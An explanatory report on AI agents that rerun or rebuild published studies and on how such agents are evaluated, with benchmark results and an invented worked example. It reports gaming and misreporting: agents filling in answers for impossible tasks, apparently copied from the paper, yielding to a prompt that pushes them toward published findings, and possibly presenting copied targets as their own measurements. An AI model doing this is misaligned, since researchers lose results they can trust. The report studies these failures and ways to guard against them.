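# Automated replication of research and synthetic data in model evaluation

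## What it means to replicate a study or test a model automatically

In automated replication, AI agents repeat published studies. An agent here is a language model that runs commands, writes files and works through many steps toward a goal. The studies come mostly from machine learning and the social sciences, where the data and analysis are already on a computer. In automated model evaluation, language models write test questions for other models, play the part of users, or grade the answers. The two practices overlap because repeating a study has become a common test of what an agent can do.

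People have long checked research by hand, which takes a lot of work. SCORE, a US defence research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science, ran from 2019 to 2026 and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its teams reran the analyses of only 143 papers and tested only 164 on new data. AI companies have a further reason to care about how research is checked. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both report letting agents run more of their experiments, while their researchers still judge which results to trust.

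### Three ways to repeat a study

Reproduction means rerunning a study's original code on its original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. Reimplementation means writing new code from the paper's description, running it, and comparing the results with those reported. Replication on new data means testing the same claim with data the original study did not use. In *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, Dreber and Johannesson (2023) make nearly the same distinctions under other names and add a robustness check, in which analysts use the same data but make different, equally defensible analytical choices.

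An invented study shows how these checks can give different results. Suppose a team publishes a new method for training image classifiers. With standard training, the team's classifier names the right species in 76% of 2,000 test photographs of mushrooms. With the new method, it gets 79% right. The team claims that its method adds three percentage points to the classifier's accuracy.

An agent downloads the code and photographs, runs everything, and obtains 76.0% and 79.0%, so the reproduction has succeeded. In many cases one should expect close to bit-for-bit agreement, according to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), so a mismatch would have pointed to a coding slip, a copying error or a change in the software. A match makes such errors unlikely but establishes little else. Rerunning a flawed analysis gives the same flawed answer, so incorrect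 research can still be reproducible, as a journal editor who runs these checks points out in Social Science Space's *A Psychologist Explains Replication and Why It's Not the Same as Reproducibility* (2025).

A different agent, which has the paper and the photographs but not the code, writes both training procedures itself. It obtains 76.1% and 76.5%, so the gain almost disappears. Comparing the two programs shows that the original code goes through the training photographs 90 times under the new method but only 60 times under the standard one, a difference not mentioned in the paper. With 90 passes, standard training also reaches 78.7%, so most of the three-point gain came from longer training.

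This failure was informative because somebody traced its cause. The agent could equally have misread the text or guessed wrongly at a setting the paper left out, and the numbers would have looked the same. A successful reimplementation is easier to interpret. It shows that the written description is enough to reproduce the result and that the result does not depend on quirks of the original program, though it may still depend on quirks of the data.

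Finally, someone collects 2,000 new photographs of the same species. The classifiers from the original code score 71.2% and 74.0% on these photographs, while those from the rewritten code score 71.3% and 71.6%.

| Attempt on the invented study | Standard training | New method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 76.0% | 79.0% | 3.0 |
| Reproduction | 76.0% | 79.0% | 3.0 |
| Reimplementation | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.4 |
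| New photographs, authors' code | 71.2% | 74.0% | 2.8 |
| New photographs, rewritten code | 71.3% | 71.6% | 0.3 |

The study therefore also passes when the authors' code is run on new data, even though its claim is wrong. New photographs can show whether a gain extends beyond the original sample, but not that the authors credited it to the wrong cause, because the code repeats the unequal training. Other patterns of passing and failing are just as possible. A gain that exists only on the original 2,000 photographs would appear in a reproduction and a reimplementation but disappear on new photographs. A sound study can fail reproduction because the authors forgot to upload a file.

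Chance matters most when the data are new. An accuracy near 75%, measured on 2,000 photographs, has a standard error of about one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is about 1.4 points if they come from separate samples, and usually less if both classifiers are tested on the same photographs. A gain of 1.5 points on the new set would therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim. The population also matters. Dreber and Johannesson distinguish new samples from the same population, a similar one and a different one, and mushrooms photographed on another continent would be a harder test than more pictures from the same forest. The National Academies therefore caution that a failed replication does not necessarily mean anything was wrong with the original study.

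### One word, several meanings

Researchers have never agreed on names for these activities. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research (2018)*, a history of the vocabulary, describes a 2011 workshop at which two consecutive speakers gave opposite definitions of "replicable" and "reproducible". The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), so the same word can refer to different checks on older and newer badges. Staff at the Center for Open Science describe the terminology as "kind of a mess" in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The center's own "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication.

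Work on AI agents also uses "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) has agents rewrite social-science analyses from a description of the methods and calls this "reproduction". *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al.) uses "replication" for rewriting from scratch, while *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) reserves it for tests on new data. Salunkhe and colleagues use "reproduce" both for rerunning released code and for rebuilding a method without it.

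A success rate is only informative if the reader knows which kind of attempt it counts. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), part of the SCORE programme, human analysts obtained exactly the published statistics for about 75% of papers when they had the original data and code, about 43% when they had the data but wrote new code from the paper, and 11% when they also had to rebuild the dataset from its sources. Each group contained different papers, so the missing material may not explain the whole drop. Agents show a similar drop in RECLAIM, where the best agent at each level of difficulty succeeded on 41% of papers with everything released and 15% of those without code.

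A replication also needs a stated criterion for success. Miske and colleagues count a result as approximately reproduced if every statistic is within 15% of the original and every p-value is within 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the new data show a statistically significant effect in the same pattern as the original. If a repeat of the mushroom study gave a gain of 2.4 points instead of 3.0, it would fall outside the 15% band (2.55 to 3.45) but would meet the significance criterion if the test set were large enough.

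### What the agent does

An agent works in a loop. The language model issues a command, a surrounding program (the scaffold) carries it out, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step. The agent normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a mistake cannot damage anything outside it.

The agent first reads the paper and works out which experiment to repeat. Papers contain many results, so the people who set the task often choose one in advance. Salunkhe and colleagues choose the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim, and record the value that the agent must match. For the mushroom study, the record would be the 79% and the 2,000 photographs it was measured on.

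The next step is to get the software running, and even a pure rerun can fail here because research code may work only on the machine where it was written. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes archives with missing packages, incompatible versions, and file paths that exist only on the original author's computer. An agent has to identify each problem from an error message, fix it, and try again, ideally without changing the analysis.

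If a study was released without code, or the task's designers withheld it, the agent writes its own. In Kohler and colleagues' system, the agent receives a description of the methods, the original data, and a copy of each results table with the numbers blanked out, and it writes a program to fill in the blanks. The agent then runs the program, which may take seconds for a regression and many hours for a neural network. Agents in RECLAIM have a fixed amount of processor time and must decide how to use it.

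The agent then compares its numbers with the published ones and writes a report. An agent can be mistaken about its own work, or can copy the 79% from the paper and present it as its own measurement. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore treat the report's claims as unverified and have a separate model trace each number back to the run that produced it.

To replicate a study on new data, the agent must first do the extra work of finding suitable data. In ReplicatorBench, it also writes down its plan before running the analysis, as careful human replicators do. Prototyping means building and running a small first version of a new study to see whether the idea is worth pursuing. It uses much the same loop, but there is no published number to compare the result with, so it is harder to tell when the agent has gone wrong.

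### How a model evaluation fits together

A model evaluation consists of items, conditions, a grader and a score. The items are the individual questions or tasks. The conditions are the full setup in which the model attempts them, including the wording of the prompt, the tools available, how long the model may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. A grader judges how good each answer is, and a scoring rule turns those judgments into a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

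The scoring rule can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model solves a certain item on 30% of attempts and gets five independent tries. Under average accuracy, its expected score is 30%. If one success in five is enough, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If at least three of the five answers must be right, it is about 16%. All three rules are reasonable. The first measures how the model usually does, the second whether it can do the task at all, and the third whether one can rely on it.

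There are two main kinds of grader. If an answer is a number or a program, a few lines of ordinary code can check it. For an essay or a research report, evaluators increasingly use a language model with a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each mark. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check such graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

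Models can now supply much of this apparatus. They write items and reference answers, which makes those items synthetic evaluation data. They also play the customer or patient in simulated conversations, adjust prompts, grade answers, and search transcripts for signs of cheating. RECLAIM is an evaluation of this kind, with 100 papers as its items. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, read the candidate papers and proposed the result to match in each, and another graded the runs. People audited the selected papers and scored the runs separately to check the grader. MiniMax-M2.7 was also one of the four agents under test, but it came last, so it seems to have gained no great advantage from proposing the targets. People still have to decide what the test is for, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can bias even this decision toward what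 a machine can easily score.

Any benchmark can be contaminated, meaning that the model saw the test material or its answers in training or can look them up during the test. A contaminated score reflects memory or search instead of the skill the evaluator meant to measure. Replication tasks are especially vulnerable because the answers are already published. Evaluators can block internet access, use papers that appeared after the model's training data ends, or keep the test secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built an evaluation programme on data that models have not seen.

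### Continuing development and releasing a system

Developers use evaluations to make development decisions, such as whether to keep a change to a system's training, pay for a larger run, or drop the idea. These decisions mostly depend on comparisons. If the mushroom classifier improves from 76% to 79% under fair conditions, its makers have a reason to continue. If the gain turns out not to be real, they have lost some time and computing, and the next experiment may well reveal the mistake.

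A release decision is about whether to let other people use the system. It depends on whether the system is good enough and safe enough for a stated use, by stated users, under stated conditions. The three-point gain is hardly relevant to that. A classifier with 79% accuracy still misnames 420 of the 2,000 mushrooms, and it matters a great deal which ones. A museum might use it to sort photographs that an expert will look at anyway. But if an app that tells walkers what they can eat labels a single deadly species as edible, it could kill someone.

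The two decisions therefore need different evidence. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing the statistic to suit the purpose, for instance average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. Rare failures are much harder to measure than averages. Suppose the classifier makes no deadly error on 2,000 photographs drawn at random from those its users would take. By a standard approximation, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is three divided by the number of photographs, or 0.15%, which would still allow 1,500 deadly errors in a million uses. This limit no longer holds if the users' photographs differ from the test photographs.

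## Rerunning published analyses from the authors' code and data

Reproduction is the simplest kind of replication to automate, because the agent starts with the authors' code and data. Many journals now require authors to deposit a replication package, which contains the data, the analysis code and usually some instructions. Anyone should be able to download the package, run it and compare the output with the published tables, but the code often will not run on a different computer.

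### Why old code stops working

Social scientists often analyse their data in R, Python or Stata, a commercial statistics program. All three depend on add-ons, and old scripts often fail because an add-on is missing, a file path is wrong or the software has changed. For example, Alizadeh and colleagues tested one archive that added rows to a table with a command missing from later versions of pandas, a Python library. Two others ran only in RStudio, a program for editing R code.

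Most of these faults have mechanical repairs. The agent installs the add-on, points the script to the right folder, or replaces the old command with its modern equivalent. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) list the faults they met while running packages from 92 political science studies. Some scripts called a second script by a slightly wrong name, some used commands from before Stata 11, and some tried to open a graph window on a machine without a display. Xu and Yang had not anticipated about 40% of the fault types they eventually fixed. Unanticipated faults are the main reason to use a language model, which can read an unfamiliar error message and suggest a cause, whereas a fixed repair program handles only the faults its developers thought of.

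A repair can also let code run to the end but give a wrong number. Stata, for example, keeps a record of which observations the latest regression used, and later commands often rely on it. If a repair lets the script skip a regression that fails, the record becomes invalid, and the next command may use the wrong rows without an error message. Xu and Yang added a rule that finds the regression the record depends on and reruns it. They detected many such silent failures only by checking the results of one stage against those of another.

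In their system, therefore, the language model, Claude, reads error messages and chooses the next step, while fixed programs prepare the data and run the regressions. The same version of the system always gives the same numbers for the same package, and a person must review each new repair rule before it enters the system. General coding agents have more freedom. Those that Alizadeh and colleagues tested wrote their own repairs as they worked, with instructions to preserve the original analysis where possible and to log every fix.

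### How often agents succeed

Alizadeh and colleagues wanted to measure the agent's skill separately from the quality of the package. They collected 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication, ran each package by hand three times, and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They wrote 211 questions about these results, such as the value of a coefficient to three decimal places or which measure has the largest effect in a figure. They added ten questions that were unanswerable from the package because data were missing. For example, one study of cheating in online surveys used German and American samples but released only the German one, so the correct answer to a question about the American sample is "No Data".

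The resulting benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, therefore has 221 tasks. Research assistants removed titles, authors' names and saved results from the packages, and the agents had no web access. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.6, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%, averaged over three runs.

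A stricter measure counts a paper as reproduced only if the agent answers every question about it correctly. On this measure, Claude Code scored 78.0% and Codex 35.8%. Each paper has about four tasks, so if errors were randomly distributed, the expected scores would be about 76% (0.934⁴) for Claude Code and 15% (0.621⁴) for Codex. Claude Code's score is close to this, which suggests occasional errors spread over many papers. Codex scored well above 15%, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain papers, as would happen if some packages never ran.

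The failure records fit this explanation. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, while Claude Code always produced one. Codex failed to answer most often on Stata packages, where it produced no answer for 38.9% of tasks. For at least three of these packages, it found no copy of Stata on the machine, and its instructions told it to translate Stata code into R. Codex also made mistakes on the tasks it did answer, getting only 75.5% of them right.

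Alizadeh and colleagues gave the two agents different instructions. Codex averaged only 47.2% with the prompt written for Claude Code, so they added guidance on fixing paths and add-ons. This raised its score by 15 points, but it still scored lower than Claude Code. The result compares two products in one particular setup, and the gain from a better prompt shows how much the setup matters.

These rates also apply only to packages that work. Alizadeh and colleagues expect lower performance on the incomplete and badly documented packages that researchers often meet. They cite an older benchmark, REPRO-Bench, which includes 112 papers with both strong and weak reproducibility. The agent has to grade each paper from 1 to 4, and the best system in 2025 chose the right grade only 36.6% of the time. That system was weaker than Claude Code, but its task was also harder because it had to judge whether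 a paper's findings held up, whereas an agent on SocSci-Repro-Bench mostly has to extract a number that is known to be there.

### Memory as an alternative explanation

An agent might score well because it saw the published results in training. To check for this, Alizadeh and colleagues compared Claude Code's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff. It scored 93.3% on the older papers and 96.2% on the newer ones. They also had the agents guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year from the anonymous package. Claude Code got all four right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%), and Codex for none. An agent could remember a coefficient without being able to name its source, but widespread memorisation would probably have led to higher scores on the older papers and more correct guesses.

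Alizadeh and colleagues also used CORE-Bench, an earlier reproduction benchmark with 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. When it appeared in 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the tasks at the hardest level. A later evaluation with Claude Opus 4.1 reached 51.1%. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on the 28 social science papers, and both agents answered everything correctly. That part of the benchmark is now saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one.

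CORE-Bench's packages include paper titles and authors' names. When Alizadeh and colleagues removed them, Claude Code's success rate fell from 100% to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's from 100% to 76.5%. At the level of whole papers, the rates fell to 81.0% and 69.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents achieved their perfect scores partly by using these details to retrieve or infer answers.

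However, Codex's rate of outright failure rose from zero to 16.7% of tasks, although a paper's title should not affect whether its code runs. Codex may previously have answered some questions without getting the code to work, which would support the conclusion. Or removing the names may have broken some packages, for instance by changing a folder name that a script relied on, in which case the test itself would have caused part of the drop. Either way, the original 100% is not good evidence that the agents can run every package. The packages were also unusually tidy, since they come from Code Ocean, a platform that stores each study with a working software environment.

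### Showing the agent the expected answer

A person who checks a paper normally reads it first. Reading the paper helps an agent understand what the code is supposed to do, but it also shows the agent the numbers it is supposed to obtain independently.

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with the original paper added to each package. They then ran it a third time with both the paper and a prompt that pushed the agent toward the published findings. The prompt was written as if by a lead researcher who wanted to report uncertainty openly. It sounded like an ordinary request for a robustness check, but it told the agent to try other defensible analyses and pick whichever results came closest to the published ones.

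| What the agent received | Claude Code, all 221 tasks | Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | Codex, all 221 tasks | Codex, 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and confirming prompt | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

The important changes are on the impossible tasks. Both agents always recognised that the data were missing when they did not have the paper, but Claude Code gave a number in more than a third of its attempts when it had the paper, apparently taking the figure from there.

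Alizadeh and colleagues treat the lower scores under the confirming prompt as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give people the answer they seem to want. For Claude Code, they compare its 70.0% under that prompt with the 100% it scored without the paper. But the prompt was given together with the paper, and Claude Code scored only 63.3% with the paper alone. Access to the paper therefore accounts for the whole drop, and adding the prompt did not measurably lower the score further. Codex still scored 90.0% with the paper alone, but fell to 60.0% when the prompt was added.

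These results come from ten tasks, each tried three times. Claude Code's 63.3% and 70.0% are 19 and 21 correct answers out of 30, which is no real difference. Codex fell from 27 to 18, a larger change, but three tasks going wrong in every run could produce it. Claude Code's drop from 30 to 19 is also large, but 63.3% is only a rough estimate of how an agent behaves when data are missing.

The gains on the other tasks are hard to interpret. Codex left 17.8% of tasks unanswered with code and data alone, but only 0.5% under the confirming prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pressure made it persist through errors. They may be right, but accuracy cannot distinguish persistence from copying on the 211 possible tasks, because the published number is always the right answer by design. An agent that gave up on the code and copied the number from the paper would also score full marks.

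SocSci-Repro-Bench leaves out the case that a reproduction check most needs to catch, in which the code runs properly but gives a different number from the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues warn of such a case, where a package gives an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08 but the paper reports 0.18 and 0.03. An agent trying to confirm the paper could drop observations or change the control variables until it reaches 0.18. Alizadeh and colleagues did not measure how often agents would do this, because their experiment contained no such discrepancies.

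A simple precaution is to withhold the published results from the agent that runs the code and have a separate program compare them with the agent's output. The blanked-out tables that Kohler and colleagues use for reimplementation serve the same purpose. Without the results, the agent loses some useful context, but this lowered Claude Code's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

### Running hundreds or thousands of packages

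Xu and Yang used their system to check a sample of 384 papers, eight a year from each of three leading political science journals from 2010 to 2025. The sample included papers whose replication packages were missing or broken. The system downloaded each package, ran all the code, and compared the output with every coefficient in the regression tables of the main text. A paper counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient matched after rounding.

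Of the 384 papers, 109 had no public package and another 24 depended on data that the authors could not share. Of the remaining 251 papers, 237 (94.4%) were fully reproducible. The other 14 mostly lacked a file or exceeded what the system could reconstruct. Xu and Yang classified only one paper as having code that ran but clearly disagreed with the printed results.

In one of their examples, a 2017 paper on vote buying in Colombia came with 25 Stata scripts. The system matched 31 of the paper's 35 coefficients, and the other four needed data from a survey whose owners restrict access. The paper therefore counted only as "largely reproducible", although nothing was wrong with its code. The run, including some further statistical tests, took less than four minutes.

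Repairs raised the success rate modestly. Xu and Yang list ten packages in which the system fixed errors such as missing Stata add-ons or a misnamed data column, nine of them completely. Had those nine failed, the success rate would have been about 91%. This count excludes routine changes to file paths, which the system made wherever needed.

The 94.4% is due in large part to the journals' own policies. Weighted to represent all the quantitative papers in these journals, the share that is fully reproducible rose from 29.6% before they adopted data-sharing rules to 79.8% afterwards. It was highest, at 84.4%, at the *American Journal of Political Science*, which has had an outside institute run accepted authors' code since 2015. A person had therefore run many of the packages before the AI system received them. The system would have much more trouble in a field without such checks.

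The criterion for success was also narrow. The system ignored figures and descriptive tables, and it did not check standard errors, which are needed to judge statistical significance. It could also match some numbers by luck. If a paper reports a coefficient as 0.03 and the code produces hundreds of coefficients, an unrelated one may well round to 0.03, but a whole table is unlikely to match by chance.

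A better test of the system's accuracy comes from 67 older studies that a research team had already reproduced by hand. Twelve of the studies' packages were no longer online, but the system reproduced all 67 once Xu and Yang supplied archived copies. Xu and Yang had refined the system on these same studies, however, and caution that it may do less well on new ones.

The figure is similar in business research. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026), an agent located the data and relevant code in packages from *Management Science* and *Marketing Science*. The authors' code then reproduced the printed value exactly in 279 of 301 cases (93%).

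In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. Their system flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%.

Most of the contrast probably comes from what each project counted, since economists are unlikely to be that much more careless than political scientists. Xu and Yang looked only at coefficients in the main tables, while Schwartz and colleagues included the appendices, which in economics can run to dozens of pages. If an article and its appendix contained 500 numbers, and each had a 0.3% chance of differing from the code's output, then 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78% of articles, would have at least one discrepancy. The 500 and the 0.3% are invented, but the example shows that a figure of this size is compatible with very accurate papers.

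The count of 3,460 includes everything the system flagged, whether or not a person confirmed it, so some of the flags may be wrong. It also does not separate a misprinted digit in an appendix from a mistake that overturns a main result. Human checks of other papers give a rough idea of how many serious errors to expect. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports that such checks of 110 economics and political science papers found coding errors in about 25% of studies, excluding minor problems such as missing add-ons and broken paths.

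More recently, *The Economist* and the verification company Refine used several AI models to review 100 papers from the top five economics journals, with a human reviewer looking over the serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten contained a grave error (*The Economist*, quoted in Cowen 2026, *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*). The exercise did not rerun the papers' code, so these rates do not carry over directly to reruns. Still, it suggests that a long list of flagged problems can contain very few that matter.

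Besides reproducing results, Schwartz and colleagues' system tested whether the findings of 1,908 articles depended on a few data points. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change is less alarming if the original estimate was near zero, since going from 0.01 to −0.01 is a change of 200%. The system also found ways to make a calculation more than ten times faster in 496 articles and proposed new analyses for 923.

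Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models and so has an interest in showing what they can do. The paper discloses this role, states that Anthropic does not endorse the results, and mentions further relationships of at least one author. The work is also unfinished. Schwartz and colleagues are still improving the system as they learn from individual cases, and their computations are less complete for appendices than for the articles themselves.

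### Comparison with human teams

None of these projects shows whether agents do better than people on the same papers. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team received a published study and its package, and had seven hours to work. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not look at the paper, code or data themselves.

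Each team had to reproduce a few selected results, search for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claims under test.

| Average result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
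| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT had no measurable advantage in reproducing results over teams without it, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. In focus groups afterwards, members of AI-led teams described long debugging loops and reasoning that ChatGPT had hallucinated.

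The models in this experiment are now very old. The teams worked between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o also produced the 19% score on CORE-Bench that year. ChatGPT could run only Python, but the studies used Stata or R, so AI-led teams often had to run code on their own machines and report back what happened. An agent like Claude Code runs the code, reads the error and tries again without a person's help. The 37% is therefore weak evidence of how often a current agent would succeed, and Brodeur and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what AI could do.

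The results on coding errors are harder to dismiss, because the newer studies of agents did not test the same skill. SocSci-Repro-Bench contains no coding errors to find, and Xu and Yang's system checks whether the code produces the published numbers, not whether the code is correct. Finding a wrongly merged dataset or a badly defined variable requires some understanding of what the study was meant to do. People were not good at it either. Brodeur and colleagues chose studies with errors they already knew about, and the average team across all three groups missed 85% of those errors. The organisers had reproduced the selected results beforehand with only minimal adjustments, such as new file paths, so a successful rerun did not reveal the errors.

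## Rebuilding a study from the paper alone

A reimplementation can catch mistakes in the original code that a rerun would only repeat. It is also much harder, because the agent has to work out every detail the paper leaves out.

### What a paper leaves out

Kohler and colleagues give simple examples of details that papers leave out. One study had to pick out Democrats in a dataset that records party as a number, but the paper did not say which number. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while another agent, running GPT-5.4, correctly assumed it was 200. A different paper reported an F-statistic without saying which of several versions the software had calculated. Few readers would notice such omissions, but a wrong guess changes the results.

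Machine learning papers have similar gaps. Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each of the 100 experiments in RECLAIM required, but the paper gave the figure directly for only 20 of them. A wrong guess may also go unnoticed for a long time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* that a discrepancy may appear only after hours of running, and that the cause could lie in the reading of the paper, the data processing, the model's design or the training settings.

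People also find it hard to rebuild a study from the paper alone. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a sustained effort to rebuild 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code, which succeeded for 162 (64%).

### Machine learning papers from scratch

The best-known test of this skill is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Agents had to rebuild 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the scoring rubrics, which total 8,316 items. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the available credit. OpenAI's o1 earned 13.2% and GPT-4o 4.1%. Machine learning PhD students and graduates reached 41% in 48 hours, though they attempted only some of the papers.

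These scores include partial credit, so the agent could have reached 21% by earning some credit on each of the 20 papers without fully rebuilding any of them.

Scores have since risen, but far less than on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun released code and now solve nearly everything. Chen and colleagues tested newer agents on all 20 papers. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%, with scores on individual papers ranging from 1.5% to 57%. Their own system, AiScientist, scored 33.7% with GLM-5, an open-weight model (one anyone can download). AiScientist divides the work among several agents, which keep their plans, logs and failed attempts in shared files so that later agents can build on them. Without the shared files, it scored 6.4 points lower. The grader was a newer model than the one used in 2025, so the rise from 21% is only approximate.

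Some published scores are much higher. *DeepCode* (2025) reports 73.5% and *DeepRepro* (2026) 75.1%, but both used PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades the code without running it or checking any results (*What Makes AI Research Replicable*, 2025). *DeepCode* also reports 75.9% on a few of the papers, against 72.4% for the best of three attempts by doctoral students, and presents this as surpassing experts. But human researchers scored only 41% when their code had to run and produce the right results, so code that scores well on Code-Dev may still be far from a working experiment. OpenAI's figures in its GPT-5.2 system card are not comparable either, because they cover only the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data.

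*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) is a harder test of the newest models. Its 93 tasks come from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and require the agent to operate specialised simulation software. The evaluators rerun each submitted program from scratch in a clean environment and score only what that run produces. The ten agents tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best average score was 59.1%. A full success required a score above 90%. No agent achieved that on more than 13 tasks, and on 71 tasks none of them did.

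*PAPERBENCHX* reports that agents often made good progress on building and running the simulation but failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim. A simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers for the wrong physical system. Older models showed a similar pattern in *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), for which ten authors of astrophysics papers rated agents' attempts to repeat their own work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 4.3 out of 5 for understanding what the task intended, but only 3.4 for carrying it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had smaller gaps in the same direction.

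### Fixing the target in advance

An average rubric score does not show whether a particular finding was reproduced. RECLAIM, released in September 2026, tests this directly. It uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each paper before any agent started.

One of the papers presents SharpZO, a method for adapting an image-text model to a new task. SharpZO only runs the network forward and uses the outputs to work out which adjustments help, whereas the usual method passes error signals backward through the network. The chosen experiment uses CLIP, a standard model of this kind, and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes. SharpZO adapts CLIP using 16 labelled examples of each class, and CLIP then classifies the test images. The target was the paper's reported accuracy of 79.42%.

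The agent receives the paper, links to the released material, and the target. It isn't given the settings that produced the target and must find them in the paper. It then has to reach the target by running its own experiment, and copying 79.42% from the paper scores zero. Because the target is fixed, the agent cannot run several experiments and report whichever one came out well.

If a paper states no tolerance, RECLAIM accepts any result within 5% of the target, so a target of 79.42% allows roughly 75.4% to 83.4%. That range is wide for a field in which papers often claim gains of a few points. In the invented mushroom study, the rewritten code scored 76.5% with the new method, against a published 79%. It would pass because the range starts at 75.05%, even though the gain over standard training had almost disappeared. Meeting such a target shows that an agent can rebuild a method, but not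 that the method is better than earlier ones. Of the 100 targets, 62 are single values like this one. Another 21 require the agent's result to beat a stated baseline, which comes closer to testing the claim.

Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers by what their authors had released. Run papers come with code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the agent only has to run the code. Retrain papers lack the weights, so the agent must train the model first. Reimplement papers lack code, so the agent has to write it.

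| Share of papers reproduced | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |
| All four | 23% | 22% | 10% |

Across all four agents, missing weights made almost no difference to the success rate, while missing code cut it by more than half. The papers without code also needed the most computing, which may explain some of that drop. The best rates are 41%, 27% and 15%, but the drop from 41% to 27% comes from one agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and could easily be chance with so few papers.

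Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these four were not the strongest models of the time. The strongest models would probably have done better. On *PaperBench*, GPT-5.5 scored 29.5%, against 22.6% for GLM-5 in a simple scaffold. A gap of that size is noticeable, but it would not bring a 15% success rate close to reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues also ran each agent only once per paper, and 15% of 33 papers is only five successes.

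### Unspent budgets and unchecked code

The agents in RECLAIM rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average, and Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that computing power was not the limiting factor.

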